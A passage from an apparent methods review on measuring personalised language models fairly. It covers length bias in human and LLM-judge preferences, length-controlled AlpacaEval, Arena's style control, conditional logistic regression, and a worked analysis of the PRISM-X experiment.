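The problem matters only if people differ in how much length they want. The best evidence comes from real votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates voters' tastes from about 115,000 comparisons, controlling for each answer's accuracy, formatting and source model. For the average voter, an answer one standard deviation longer on a logarithmic scale had log-odds of winning that were 0.39 higher, which gives it a 60% chance against an otherwise identical answer.

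The standard deviation of this preference across voters was 0.30. The longer answer would therefore have a 67% chance of being preferred by a voter one standard deviation above the average, and a 52% chance with a voter one below. About 9% of voters would prefer the shorter answer, an estimate that assumes tastes are normally distributed.

In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that style preferences vary with personality. They had people adjust an answer's style with sliders until they liked it best, then compared these choices with their personality scores. More extraverted users preferred answers with less "richness" of information and simpler vocabulary. But the study had only 10 users and 162 usable choices, and richness isn't necessarily the same as length.

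The largest differences come from simulated users. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) had LLM judges compare answers to programming problems from the point of view of four invented users. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, when the judge played a beginner, and 91% when it played an advanced developer. When the researchers read the answers, they noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to be concise, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length like a tutor. They did not vary length separately, so tone or the amount of explanation could also be responsible.

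Itzhak and colleagues then rewrote the problems as each user might have put them. GPT-5.1's win rate rose to 77% with the beginner and fell to 58% with the advanced developer. Neutral rewording left the original pattern almost unchanged. A model can evidently adapt when the prompt makes the user's needs clear, so part of an apparently fixed difference between two models may disappear once users ask for what they want. In a small check on the original problems, six graduate students agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time, but they too were judging for invented users.

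Real people's tastes therefore differ, but most people seem to lean towards longer answers. People like Ben probably exist, but as a minority. An experiment with simulated users whose descriptions call for opposite styles will overstate how much a personal model can gain by adapting the length of its answers.

### Separating personal fit from general appeal

Researchers can test personal fit without first deciding how much of the preference for length is legitimate, by asking each person to judge both their own model and someone else's. Suppose model A learned from Ana's choices and model B from Ben's. Both models answer the same prompts, and both people choose between the answers. If A wins 80% of the time with both Ana and Ben, it is the better model. If it wins 80% with Ana but 20% with Ben, each person prefers their own model.

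In the notation above, with $\Delta\ell$ as the extra length of A's answer, the difference between Ana's and Ben's log-odds of choosing A is

$$(q_{\text{Ana}} - q_{\text{Ben}}) + (b_{\text{Ana}} - b_{\text{Ben}})\,\Delta\ell$$

If Ana and Ben like longer answers equally, the length term is zero, because they are looking at the same two answers. If Ana likes length more than Ben does, the term remains and counts towards personal fit.

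A partial difference is harder to interpret than a complete reversal. If A wins 80% of the time with Ana and 60% with Ben, Ben may just be a less consistent judge of the same quality. Averaging over many pairs of people largely solves this, because some of the less consistent judges will have the better model and others the worse one.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which builds a personal model without training one for each user. The method first trains a set of small add-ons to a shared model, each on a different quality such as coherence or imagery. It then estimates from a user's choices how much that user values each quality, and combines the add-ons in those proportions.

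The users were simulated. For story writing, one was a children's librarian who wanted stories with clear language and reassuring endings to read to six- to nine-year-olds. Another was a literary magazine's fiction editor, who valued restraint and precise images and was described as giving no credit for extra length by itself. The researchers tested six pairs of simulated users across three tasks, and in every pair each user preferred the model fitted to their own choices.

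To check that length alone didn't explain this, Shen and colleagues repeated the test on answers whose word counts differed by at most 10%. They also ran a stricter version in which the answers had similar reading difficulty.

| Story pairs included | Librarian model's wins, Librarian judging | Librarian model's wins, Literary editor judging | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
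| Similar length | 54 of 55 | 5 of 49 | 88 (78 to 96) |
| Similar length and reading difficulty | 33 of 33 | 3 of 34 | 91 (81 to 100) |

A shared preference for length could not have produced this reversal, even if the stories had not been matched for length. The matching addresses the possibility that the two simulated users differed only in how long they liked stories to be. They still disagreed almost completely about stories of nearly equal length, so the models must have learned something about them other than their preferences for length.

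The researchers caution that matching selects a subset of the stories and doesn't identify a causal effect with length removed. Only about a tenth of the 500 story prompts in the full test contribute to the result, and prompts on which two such different models write similar amounts may be unusual. The simulated judges are also far more predictable than people, because the same description guided both the choices used to build the model and the later judgements.

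One of the researchers also did the test by hand on image captions, judging first as a picture-book reader and then as a magazine editor. The model fitted to the role won 89 to 5 for the reader and 93 to 3 for the editor, with a few ties. This shows that the method can learn from a human's choices. But one person played both roles and knew what result the researchers hoped for, so the test gives little evidence about differences between real users.

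The choice of prompts also matters. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) presents preference data for 50 famous people, with GPT-4 choosing answers on their behalf. The researchers trained a separate model for each of ten of these people, then tested it on that person's preferences and on those of the other nine. Training also improved results for the other nine on questions that a particular person might ask, but not on questions chosen to divide people, such as those about politics or diet.

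Some of the improvement on everyday questions therefore came from general appeal. Without the other nine people in the experiment, that part would have looked like an effect of personalisation. The experiment measured whether a model gave the preferred answer a higher average probability per token, so it doesn't show which newly written answers people would choose.

### Which systems to compare

A personal model and a prompted model differ in several ways at once, so comparing only these two cannot show which differences caused the result. Adding other systems allows comparisons in which fewer things change. PRISM-X included the first four comparisons in the table.

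| Comparison | Main difference | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted and generic | A written description of the user | Used with real users |
| Pooled and generic | Further preference training | Used with real users |
| Personal and pooled | Parameters for each user | Used with real users |
| Personal and prompted | Description, further training, individual parameters and length | Used with real users |
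| Personal and prompted, with the prompted model told to match the personal model's length | As above, but with similar lengths | Proposal |
| A person's own model and someone else's | Whose choices shaped the model | Used with simulated users; proposal for real ones |

The pooled model is especially useful because its training is much the same as the personal model's. If the personal model beats the prompted one but only ties with the pooled one, the individual parameters have added little. Testing whether a personal model fits its user still requires comparing it with someone else's personal model. A personal model might beat the pooled one for a general reason, such as extra parameters that helped it learn what everybody likes, and it would then do equally well with other users.

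### The design, step by step

The steps below suit an experiment with real users. The developer should choose the main question beforehand, because having this many comparisons makes it easy to pick a favourable one afterwards.

1. **Build all the systems from the same underlying model (used).** Kirk and colleagues did this for their generic, pooled and personal models, and for half of their prompted ones. The other half used a larger model, which helps to show whether prompting needs a more capable model to work well.

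2. **Write a strong prompt (used in part).** A prompt that gives only a user's age and job is a weak opponent. In the study by Fradkin and colleagues, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro about a user's tastes in style gave it a win rate of 68% against its ordinary answers. This figure comes from a statistical model of voters' choices, with no new human judgements, and it depends partly on how much users value links. Even so, a prompt that describes the kind of answer a person likes is a fairer test of prompting than one that describes only the person.

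3. **Pilot the lengths (proposal).** Have every system answer about 100 typical prompts several times, and compare the full range of lengths as well as the averages. If one system's answers are nearly all longer than another's, no later adjustment can show reliably how they would compare at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, which doesn't check that each model has written both short and long answers. In one of that paper's own experiments, training lengthened answers by 1,883 characters on average, and it warns that the adjusted result may be inaccurate.

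The pilot also shows how many judgements to collect. About 780 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% at the 5% significance level. If only one pair in ten has answers of similar length, a comparison restricted to those pairs needs about 7,800 pairs in total. Without such planning, too few pairs may remain. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on medical chat models, compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 516 questions, but for four of the models only 6 to 50 questions had answers within 20% of each other in length. With 50 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate extends about 14 percentage points either way.

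4. **Add a prompted system told to match the fine-tuned length (proposal).** A single target would be crude, because some questions need longer answers than others. It is better to generate the fine-tuned model's answer first and give its length to the prompted model as a target. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when their lengths don't overlap, but doesn't test the idea.

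*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) prompted three versions of a model to write answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, though it measured compliance with rules rather than preference. With a target of 800, one version's median answer had 620 characters and another's had 1,062. A developer should therefore check the actual lengths in the pilot and change the prompt's wording or the target if they are far off. Cutting answers short with a token limit is a poor substitute because it can remove the content under test.

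The Korean study compared the versions by assigned length because their actual length was itself a result of training. Assigned length reproduced most of one gap in compliance. As the study noted, this shows that length was enough to produce the gap, but doesn't prove that it caused the original one. Similarly, if the prompted model matches the fine-tuned one when it writes more, that doesn't prove the fine-tuned model won because of length. It does show that an extra line in the prompt can work as well as fine-tuning for these users, which may be all a company needs to know.

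If resources allow, the developer can also tell the fine-tuned model to write as briefly as the prompted one. If the fine-tuned model wins both tests, padding in the prompted model's longer answers is unlikely to be the reason. A strict limit for every system, like the 50 words requested in the original PRISM study, is simpler but hides any benefit from adapting length to the user.

5. **Ask for a choice after the first answer (used).** In PRISM-X, people wrote one prompt, saw an unlabelled answer from each system in random positions, and chose their favourite before continuing. At that point, every system has responded to the same words. Later on, people may talk more to a system because they like it, so a long conversation can be a result of preference as well as a cause. A second judgement at the end is still worth collecting, because users of a real product have whole conversations.

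It is better to spread judgements over many prompts than to collect many on a few answers. Fradkin and colleagues found that when one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the variation in its answers' appeal was about as large as the gain from picking the best model for that prompt.

6. **Record every answer's length and each user's stated taste (used in part).** PRISM-X recorded length and had users' own descriptions of how they wanted an AI to behave. Such descriptions seem fairly durable, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. A direct question about length would be an addition. Participants should answer it before seeing any of the systems' answers, so that the answers can't influence what they say. They should also be able to say that it depends, because someone who usually likes detail may want one sentence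 today. The developer can then check whether people who ask for short answers really choose them, and whether the personal model writes less for those people.

7. **Include someone else's personal model (proposal for real users).** Each participant chooses between an answer from their own model and one from another participant's, without knowing which is which. The other participant should be picked at random, as choosing people with opposite views would exaggerate the typical benefit. Some prompts should be the participant's own, and others should be shared questions on which people tend to disagree. Two personal models from the same training run will often write similar amounts on average, so this comparison also has less of a length problem than the one between personal and prompted models.

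## Adjusting results for length

One system's answers may be longer than the other's even in a carefully planned comparison. After collecting the judgements, a researcher can estimate how the systems would compare at equal length by including length in a regression or by keeping only pairs of similar length. Because length is a mediator, both methods remove part of the effect that users would experience.

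### A small invented dataset

Suppose that judges compare a fine-tuned system, A, with a prompted system, B, on 1,000 prompts.

| Extra length of A's answer | Comparisons | A chosen | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 characters | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| 0 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| +100 characters | 400 | 263 | 66% |
| +200 characters | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 642 | 64% |

A wins 64% of comparisons overall (95% confidence interval 61% to 67%), but its answers are 90 characters longer on average, and it wins more often when the gap is larger. The simplest regression uses the earlier formula for the log-odds of choosing A:

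$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q + b\,\Delta\ell$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is A's extra length in hundreds of characters. Statistical software finds the values of $q$ and $b$ that make the observed choices most probable. Here they are $q=0.20$ and $b=0.45$. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero leaves $\sigma(0.20)$, so A would win an estimated 55% of comparisons at equal length (51% to 59%).

The matched comparison uses only the 200 pairs with answers of the same length. A won 110 of these, which is also 55%, but the confidence interval now runs from 48% to 62% and so includes 50%, a draw. The regression is more precise because it uses all 1,000 comparisons. However, it assumes that every extra 100 characters adds the same amount to the log-odds, which is true here only because the data were invented that way.

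*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* also describes a "length-balanced" win rate, which is the average of a system's win rates when its answer is longer and when it is shorter. For A, these are 70% and 44%, giving 57%. This needs no regression, but the 100 pairs in which A's answer was shorter determine half of the result.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

On each AlpacaEval instruction, the LLM judge gives a probability of preferring the tested model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model, and the average is the win rate. The length-controlled version fits this regression to the judge's preferences:

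$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, $x$ the instruction, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ the two answers. The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the tested model's general advantage. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models, and $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation, across instructions, of the difference in length between the two answers. The number $\gamma_x$ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

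$\tanh$ rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1, or at −1 for negative values. If the standard deviation is 200 characters, a gap of 100 characters becomes 0.46 and a gap of 200 becomes 0.76. Widening the gap from 400 to 800 adds less than 0.04. The formula therefore assumes that judges respond to the first few hundred extra characters and hardly respond to any beyond that.

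The instruction term makes the estimates more precise, because some instructions favour the baseline regardless of length. Estimating $\gamma_x$ requires results from many models on the same instructions, which the AlpacaEval leaderboard has. A researcher with only two systems and one judgement per prompt would have to leave this term out.

The adjusted win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero:

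$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. Most other length corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lack these properties.

To test the adjustment, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* prompted models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline, a GPT-4 Turbo model, was compared with its own ordinary answers. Its unadjusted win rate was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was verbose. After adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining gap of about ten points may be a length effect that the regression missed, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

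The adjustment also changed the leaderboard a good deal. An older GPT-4 model whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A DPO-trained Mistral model that averaged 2,616 characters fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models in common, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena's voters also tend to favour longer answers, so close agreement with them doesn't prove that the length bias is gone.

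A developer who knows the formula can exploit it by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters and leaving the best ones alone. Short answers then nearly always lose, and the regression attributes the losses to length instead of quality. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced an unadjusted win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted one of 25.9%. AlpacaEval therefore includes a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which brought the adjusted figure down to 12.2%. The length-balanced win rate was much easier to exploit, and the same truncation raised it by 40.8 points.

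Researchers still used AlpacaEval in 2026. *One Bias After Another* reported length-controlled win rates for its corrected reward models, and Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test Group Relative Reward Rescaling. Both studies used it to compare methods on fairly small models. It is less suitable for ranking leading chatbots because its usual baseline dates from November 2023.

### Style control on Arena

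A public leaderboard has to compare hundreds of models at once. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression behind its rankings:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big), \qquad z_s = \mathrm{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_{A,s}-f_{B,s}}{f_{A,s}+f_{B,s}}\Big)$$

Each model has a strength, $\beta$. The $f$ values are an answer's length in tokens and its counts of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The coefficient $\gamma_s$ is the effect of style feature $s$ on the vote. Normalising puts the features on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

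Dividing by the sum measures each difference relative to the answers' combined length. A 20-token gap gives a ratio of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike. Style control also estimates one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A shared coefficient is more stable, but it can't allow for a model whose extra text is unusually useful or empty.

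Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore associated with length, and controlling for formatting alone would have overstated it.

Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th, and adding a control for formatting moved it to 18th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th with both controls. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with the length control alone and to 10th with both, so most of its rise came from controlling for formatting. Adjusted comparisons of personalisation methods should likewise show the effect of each control separately.

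The method has changed since then. The site's operator, then called LMArena (2025), reported that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time, and released 140,000 conversations with the token and formatting counts needed to reproduce the analysis. It has also released the code behind its rankings, with an example that uses the PRISM data. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

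According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two more terms to the regression for these four rankings in May 2026. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and the votes showed a bias towards the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if an earlier answer in the chat came from the same company. The new terms control for these two biases, just as the style terms control for length.

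Adding controls does not always make a comparison fairer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than their rival, and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason for longer are slower, and the extra reasoning did help on difficult prompts, so controlling for loading time may penalise these models for something that improves their answers.

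### Choosing among several answers

A Bradley–Terry regression handles two answers at a time. If a person picks one favourite from four, splitting the result into three separate "wins" would treat a single choice as three independent ones. Conditional logistic regression models the whole choice instead:

$$P(\text{choose } j \text{ from set } i) = \frac{\exp\big(a_{m(j)}+b\,\ell_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{k\in i}\exp\big(a_{m(k)}+b\,\ell_{ik}\big)}$$

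Choice set $i$ contains all the answers one person saw for one prompt. System $m(j)$ wrote answer $j$ and has strength $a_{m(j)}$, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the answer's length in hundreds of characters. The sum in the denominator covers every answer in the set. One system, usually the generic model, is the reference and has a strength of zero.

If four equally good answers have 200, 300, 300 and 400 characters and $b$ is 0.45, their probabilities of being chosen are about 15%, 24%, 24% and 37%, instead of 25% each. In a regression fitted to real choices, $e^b$ is the odds ratio for 100 extra characters, and $e^{a_A-a_B}$ is the odds ratio between systems A and B at equal length.

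The method is called conditional because it compares answers only within a set. If a prompt is so easy that every answer to it is good, every score in the set rises by the same amount, which cancels out. The researcher therefore doesn't need a separate term for each prompt's difficulty. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with a length term.

Kirk and colleagues used this method for the choices in PRISM-X, with clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity between one person's choices.

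The formula also assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is in the set. This can fail when two systems write alike. If people are evenly split between A and B, and the researcher adds a near-copy of A, the formula implies that each of the three will get a third of the choices. In practice, people who like A's kind of answer may divide between A and the copy, so that each gets 25% and B gets 50%. A would then look weaker than B, although neither is better.

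Pooled and personal models trained on the same data may well be this similar. To check, the researcher can drop one system, along with every set in which it was the favourite, and refit the regression. If the remaining estimates change by more than chance would explain, direct comparisons between pairs of systems are safer.

### Matching the length of the reference

Matching discards data, but a benchmark can avoid this by preparing reference answers of several lengths in advance. For AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band.

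They tested the method on the three kinds of GPT-4 answers that people had judged against the matched references. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and the table compares people's choices with GPT-4's and with the length-controlled AlpacaEval score.

| What the prompt asked for | People, matched references | GPT-4 as judge, matched references | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
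| Concise answers | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed answers | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4's choices on matched pairs were within about one percentage point of people's. The length-controlled score differed from people's votes on matched pairs by about 6, 2 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues reported errors of 24, 7 and 17 points and concluded that the score was much less accurate than GPT-4's choices on matched pairs, but they calculated these errors from people's votes on answers of unequal length, which the score isn't designed to predict.

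Even that comparison is not quite fair to the length-controlled score, because the two methods measure different things. AdapAlpaca compares a short answer with a short reference. The regression has to use the baseline's original answers to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had matched the baseline's in length.

AdapAlpaca also estimates how much DPO gains from length. DPO lengthened the average answer from about 204 to 283 words in the smallest Tülu 2 model and from 184 to 267 in the largest. The table shows the win rates before and after DPO.

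| Model size | Standard references | Matched references |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.6% to 8.3% | 5.8% to 9.0% |
| 13 billion parameters | 4.4% to 10.8% | 8.1% to 13.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.3% to 15.7% | 10.9% to 17.9% |

DPO's gains were smaller against matched references but still substantial. In percentage points, 68% to 84% of each gain remained. Log-odds give a fairer comparison because the starting win rates differ between the two columns. On that scale, 53% to 67% remained, which suggests that length accounted for a third to a half of DPO's apparent improvement on this benchmark.

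The matching is fairly loose, as a 205-word answer could be compared with a 395-word reference. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that changing a reference to fit a length may alter its quality. If GPT-4 pads its references to reach 800 words, long answers will be compared with weaker references than short ones.

### When half of the length effect is useful content

In the invented dataset, each 100 characters adds 0.45 to the log-odds. If half of that (0.225) were bias and the other half were credit for helpful detail, judges would still make the same choices. The table would therefore not change, and the regression and the matched comparison would both still give 55%.

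A judge who gave credit for the useful detail but had no length bias would have log-odds of $0.20+0.225\,\Delta\ell$. Applying this to each row of the dataset gives:

| Extra length of A's answer | Actual win rate | Win rate without the bias | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 characters | 44% | 49% | 55% |
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| +100 characters | 66% | 60% | 55% |
| +200 characters | 75% | 66% | 55% |
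| All | 64% | 60% | 55% |

The correct win rate is therefore 60%. The unadjusted rate is four points too high, and the adjusted rate is five points too low because the adjustment removed A's credit for helpful detail along with the bias.

A regression on choices and lengths alone can't find the 60%, because the same data are consistent with any split of the length effect between bias and useful content. A's fair win rate is 55% if the effect is all bias and 64% if it is all useful content. Reporting both figures gives the reader a range for the fair rate, as long as the effect is some mixture of the two and the regression has the right functional form.

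Narrowing the range takes new information, such as ratings of how much useful content each answer contains, from people who did not make the choices. The regression then becomes

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q+b\,\Delta\ell+c\,\Delta u$$

where $\Delta u$ is the difference in rated content and $c$ is its effect. The researcher sets only the length term to zero and leaves $\Delta u$ at its actual value for each pair. This works only if some long answers contain little and some short ones contain a lot. If every extra 100 characters brings the same amount of useful content, the regression can't separate $b$ from $c$.

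LMSYS gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of useful content that is correlated with length. Explaining how the model reached its answer lengthens the response and may also improve it. Style control then attributes part of that improvement to style. The same problem arises if a personalised model adds, say, advice about a user's medical condition that a generic answer would omit.

### Other ways adjustment can fail

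**The lengths barely overlap.** Suppose A's answers are always 200 or 300 characters longer than B's, with 500 comparisons at each gap, and $q$ and $b$ are the same as before. A now wins 79% of the time. The best estimate of A's win rate at equal length is still 55%, but its confidence interval runs from 36% to 72%. No pair has answers of equal length, so the regression extrapolates well beyond the data.

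Even that wide interval depends on the line being straight. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues seemed to respond more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. Judges like that would choose A equally often whether its answer was 200 or 300 characters longer. The estimated length effect would then be zero, and adjustment would leave the 79% unchanged even if A's whole lead came from length.

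AlpacaEval's scaling would not help here, because it turns the two gaps into 0.9993 and almost exactly 1, leaving almost no variation for estimating a length effect. In the original dataset, where the lengths overlap well, the same scaling gives an adjusted win rate of 56%, close to the 55% from the straight line. Large disagreement between reasonable formulas is therefore a warning that the data contain too little information about comparisons at equal length.

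**Length is partly a result of preference.** Kirk and colleagues warn of this in multi-turn conversations. If someone sends ten messages to model A and three to model B because A is more helpful, A will have written more in total even if all the replies are the same length. Adjusting for total length would then remove part of A's real advantage.

Adjusting for the average length of a reply is safer than adjusting for the total, but it can still mislead because people may ask a model they trust for more detail. Adjusting for the length of the first answer avoids this problem, but only when people choose between models right after that answer. A judgement at the end of the conversation also reflects later answers, and this adjustment doesn't account for their length.

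**People or tasks differ.** A single value of $b$ can give the wrong adjusted win rate when a personalised system adapts the length of its answers. In the earlier example, the personal model wrote more for one of Ana and Ben and less for the other, and each chose its answer 69% of the time. Because the win rate is the same whether the personal model's answer is longer or shorter, a regression with one length coefficient estimates $b$ as zero and gives an adjusted win rate of 69%, although the true figure at equal length is 50%.

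A regression can let each person's length coefficient vary around the average. Estimating this variation requires several choices from each person, and the same system must write the longer response in some and the shorter response in others. Otherwise, a preference for length can't be distinguished from a preference for the system.

The effect of length can also vary with the task. Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and made the ranking without style control the default for search while it studied the difference. A comparison that covers both emotional support and factual questions should at least estimate the length effect separately for each, then check whether the systems' adjusted ranking stays the same.

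### What to report

A reader should be able to see how much the adjustment changed the result and how far it relied on extrapolation. This requires:

- the win rate as delivered and the adjusted win rate, both with confidence intervals that allow for repeated choices by the same person;
- each system's average length and the distribution of the gaps within pairs, including how often each system wrote more;
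- the regression formula, the unit and scaling of length, and the estimated length effect;
- the text that was measured, such as the first answer or the whole conversation;
- the result from closely matched pairs, with the number of pairs and the permitted difference in length;
- the results with and without any further controls, such as formatting;
- any evidence on whether the longer answers contained more useful content.

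For the invented dataset, a short statement might read: "People chose A in 64% of 1,000 comparisons (95% confidence interval 61% to 67%). A's first answers were longer in 70% of pairs and averaged 90 characters longer across all pairs. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. We estimate that A would win 55% of comparisons at equal length (51% to 59%). It won 55% of the 200 pairs with equal lengths (48% to 62%). We did not measure whether the extra text was useful, so the adjustment may have removed some real benefit."

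## A worked case: the PRISM-X experiment

Kirk and colleagues published PRISM-X in May 2026. It tested prompted personalisation, pooled fine-tuning and personal fine-tuning on real users and compared all three with the same generic model. The two fine-tuned models won clearly, but they also wrote the longest answers. The published tables are detailed enough to estimate how much of their lead would remain at equal length.

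### The participants and their earlier choices

The training data came from PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback in 8,011 live conversations with language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). It links each rating to the person who gave it and includes details such as age and education, along with a short text by each participant on how an AI should behave. Other well-known preference datasets, such as HH-RLHF, don't record who made which choice, so researchers can't use them to train personal models.

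In September 2025, 530 of these people returned to judge models trained on their own and other participants' choices. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3%. The group was more varied than most, with people born in 52 countries, but 42% came from the UK or the US and 60% had a university degree.

PRISM contains only about five conversations per person. That is little evidence for the personal model, which had to learn how each user's tastes differed from everyone else's.

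### The four systems

The generic model was Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The prompted system had two versions of the user description. One listed only demographic details, and the other added the user's own text on how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from the user's past choices and feedback. Kirk and colleagues ran both versions on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and on a larger model with 70 billion parameters. The main results combine all four variants.

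For the pooled model, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on everybody's choices. The personal model had the same training settings but used P-DPO, with its learned block for each user. The block takes the place of ten tokens, although it doesn't correspond to any actual words. PRISM-X used a version of P-DPO that builds each user's block from a few shared ones:

$$e_u = e_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{10} c_{u,k}\,v_k$$

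$e_u$ is the block for user $u$, and $e_0$ is a generic block. The ten shared blocks, $v_1$ to $v_{10}$, can represent different types of user, and $c_{u,k}$ is the amount of block $k$ in user $u$'s mixture. The model therefore learns only ten numbers about each user.

An answer's implied score now depends on the block as well as the prompt:

$$s_\theta(x,y;e) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,e)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

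The weighted loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\kappa\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w;e_u)-s_\theta(x,y_l;e_u)\big) + (1-\kappa)\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w;e_0)-s_\theta(x,y_l;e_0)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over preference pairs together with the users who made the choices. The weight of the personal part is $\kappa$, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.5 so that the model learned equally from both parts. They also set $\beta$ to 0.5, which limits drift more strongly than the 0.1 that Park and colleagues used.

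### What participants did

Each participant completed four trials, with one on any topic they liked and one each on emotional wellbeing, values and a controversial subject. The PRISM data had no conversations specifically about emotional wellbeing, so the wellbeing trial tested whether the effects of training carried over to a new kind of topic.

In each trial, the participant sent one message and chose blind between the four systems' answers. They also picked the answer that felt most personalised, then had two minutes to talk with all four systems side by side, dividing the time as they liked. Afterwards they ranked the systems, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

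Kirk and colleagues analysed the first choice and the top-ranked system with conditional logistic regression. They analysed the ratings with a linear regression that accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others.

### Longer answers under the same word limit

All the systems had instructions to limit each answer to around 50 words. First answers averaged 306 characters for the generic model, 262 for the prompted system and 355 for the fine-tuned models, or roughly 51, 44 and 59 words at about six characters per word, including the space. Each average is reasonably close to the target, but the fine-tuned models wrote about a third more than the prompted system. Giving every system the same word limit is therefore not enough to make their answers equal in length.

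In PRISM-X, the word limit kept the generic model's answers short, so preference training could still lengthen them by adding detail that people liked. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that DPO barely changed the length of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers, which were already long.

The reason the prompted answers were shorter than the generic ones is less obvious, but the user descriptions may be partly responsible. In the one full example that Kirk and colleagues give, a retired man had written only about the value of teamwork, but GPT-4o's profile described him as favouring "informative and concise" answers and rejecting verbose ones. That profile would probably lead a model to write less. But such profiles can't explain short answers from the versions that received only demographic details.

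### The results before and after adjustment

In trials without technical errors, people chose the personal model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted system's 17.7%. If people had no preference, each share would be 25%. The table compares each system with the generic model, before and after adding length to the regressions. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

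| Outcome | System | Before length adjustment | After length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (odds ratio) | Personal | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | 1.14 (1.00 to 1.29) |
| First choice (odds ratio) | Pooled | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.16) |
| First choice (odds ratio) | Prompted | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | 0.98 (not significant) |
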